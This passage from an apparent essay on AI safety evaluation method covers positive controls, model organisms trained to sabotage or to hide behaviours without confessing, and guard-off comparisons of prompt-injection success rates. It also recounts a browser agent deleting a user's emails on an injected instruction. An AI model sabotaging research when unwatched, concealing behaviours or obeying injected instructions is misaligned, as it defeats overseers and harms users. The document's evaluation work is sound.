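This gives a limit of 13.9% for 20 violations with no misses. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms in 20 components, so it reports the same limit for false alarms and compares it with a 20% tolerance set in advance. A limit below 5% would require 59 violations without a miss.

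### Testing a model known to be unsafe

When a test concerns a model's own behaviour, the planted violation can be a whole model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) show why this is useful in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in simulated work at an AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and found no confirmed cases. A language model judge flagged some runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms.

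The researchers found it hard to tune the judge without a real case of sabotage, so they relied on human review. They acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be noticed. Running the same scenarios on a model trained to sabotage would show whether the judge and the reviewers recognise at least that kind of sabotage.

Developers already train such models, known as model organisms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's use of overt saboteurs and deceptive models to test its monitoring, and lists such checks among the evidence a risk report should contain.

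An audit's success depends heavily on the model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. To check these controls, they confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

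The agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the investigation tools. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest had learned it from example conversations, followed by stronger training not to confess. One tool raised success to 86.6% on the easiest type, but on the hardest type no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested its tools only on the easiest type would greatly overestimate them. Even the hardest type may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed without anyone planting it.

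A helpful-only model, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, can show that a task was possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which a model must run a social media influence campaign. The helpful-only version earned median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the test's two scenarios, while the released version refused. Complete inability therefore can't explain the refusals, although Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction.

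Another company's model can serve as a control that shows whether an attack still works. On a benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. The low figure for Opus 5 therefore doesn't mean that the attacks had stopped working.

### Switching the safeguard off

An evaluation can apply the idea of the guard-off test by running the same attacks with and without a safeguard. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports such a comparison for a browser agent. In one attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Without the new safeguards, the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. With them, it recognised the email as suspicious and did not delete the messages.

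VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat also reports one for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen.

| Test | Attack success without the safeguards | Attack success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude for Chrome, four browser-specific attack types | 35.7% | 0% |
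| Opus 4.8 in a browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.6 using a screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The 0% in the second row is informative because the same attacks had often worked before. In a restricted coding environment, by contrast, all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards. Adding a safeguard there couldn't have improved the result, so the test provides no evidence about whether a safeguard works.

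The first row also shows how many passes can be wrongly credited to a safeguard. The agent resisted 76.4% of the attacks before the new safeguards and 88.8% afterwards. If the safeguards never caused an attack to succeed, 86% of the later passes would have happened without them. Those passes are vacuous as evidence about the new safeguards, though they may be good evidence about the model.

"Without safeguards" also needs a definition. In the main text of its report, Anthropic describes the 23.6% as the rate without its safety mitigations, but according to a caption, earlier mitigations were still active. A later comparison avoids this ambiguity by separately testing the model alone, with the old safeguards, and with the improved ones.

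In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should always publish results from both before and after mitigation. A model may look safe only because it lacks a dangerous ability, in which case its safeguards may be too weak for a more capable successor. In July 2025 they found that most companies reported only one of the two. Practice has since improved in some areas. For example, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 compares the model's hacking ability with and without safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when its instructions included the refusal policy.

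### When a control misleads

A control can become outdated like any other test. Anthropic retired a prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A guard-off control that relies on a live model following an old attack will stop working if a newer model ignores the attack. This is safe as long as the harness treats a failed control as a problem. A control that the server skips is more dangerous, so controls belong on the list of tests that must run.

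Controls also need to be rerun when the configuration changes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a method for finding which internal features of a language model affect its output. On the small model Pythia-160M, the method detected 90% of the directions the researchers defined as controls. On the larger Pythia-410M, removing control directions often had the wrong effect, so the controls could not validate the method on that model.

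Some controls check the wrong evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe MedAgentBench, a benchmark based on simulated medical records, in which a tool returns a message that it saved each change, although no code saves anything. The benchmark's grader accepts that message as evidence. A positive control that looked for the message would pass every time, but it would fail if it read the record back instead.

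A test that catches an obvious violation may still miss a subtle one, so it helps to plant violations of several sizes, much as a laboratory checks an instrument against known quantities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used simulated data in this way before taking any measurements, including data with no effect and data with planted effects of known size. The method had to produce few false alarms, and the measured value had to rise with the size of the planted effect.

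A test can pass its controls and still have too few trials. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, looked for a physiological effect in individual people. The controls worked and the analysis found no effect, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect, so the negative result was uninformative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that when a safety test has a fixed maximum number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which seeing no harm can't be informative.

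Controls also cost money. The AuditBench comparison required 11,648 investigations, with 13 sets of tools, 56 models and 16 repetitions. A scripted control for a delete guard takes seconds, so expense is a poor reason to omit it. For expensive evaluations, several tests can share a control, as in Doc2Harness, if they depend on the same precondition.

### What a report should state

OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim being tested, the tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the budget, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for problems such as refusals. Its list doesn't mention skipped tests or positive controls. To judge whether a pass is empty, a reader also needs:

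- the number of tests planned, run and skipped, with a reason for each skip
- the number of trials in which the system met the hazard
- the number of errors and how the score treats them
- the result of each control on the configuration tested
- the score of an agent that does nothing, if the test measures behaviour

A report on the delete guard might contain these invented figures:

| Item | Result |
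|---|---|
| Claim | The guard blocks the delete tool from removing files outside the workspace |
| Scripted tests | 12 planned, 11 run and passed, 1 skipped (symbolic link; the server doesn't permit links) |
| Live trials | 100 planned, 96 completed, 4 errors |
| Trials with an outside request | 18 |
| Outside files deleted | 0 |
| Control: guard off, same request | File deleted, as expected |
| Control: two dots, but inside the workspace | File deleted, as expected |

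The guard faced an outside request in only 18 of the 100 trials, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 15%, assuming one request per trial and that these requests are typical. A headline of "no deletions in 100 trials" would suggest a limit of about 3%. The four errors might have included other outside requests. Because the symbolic link test was skipped, the report has no scripted evidence about symbolic links, and its claim should exclude them until the test has run.
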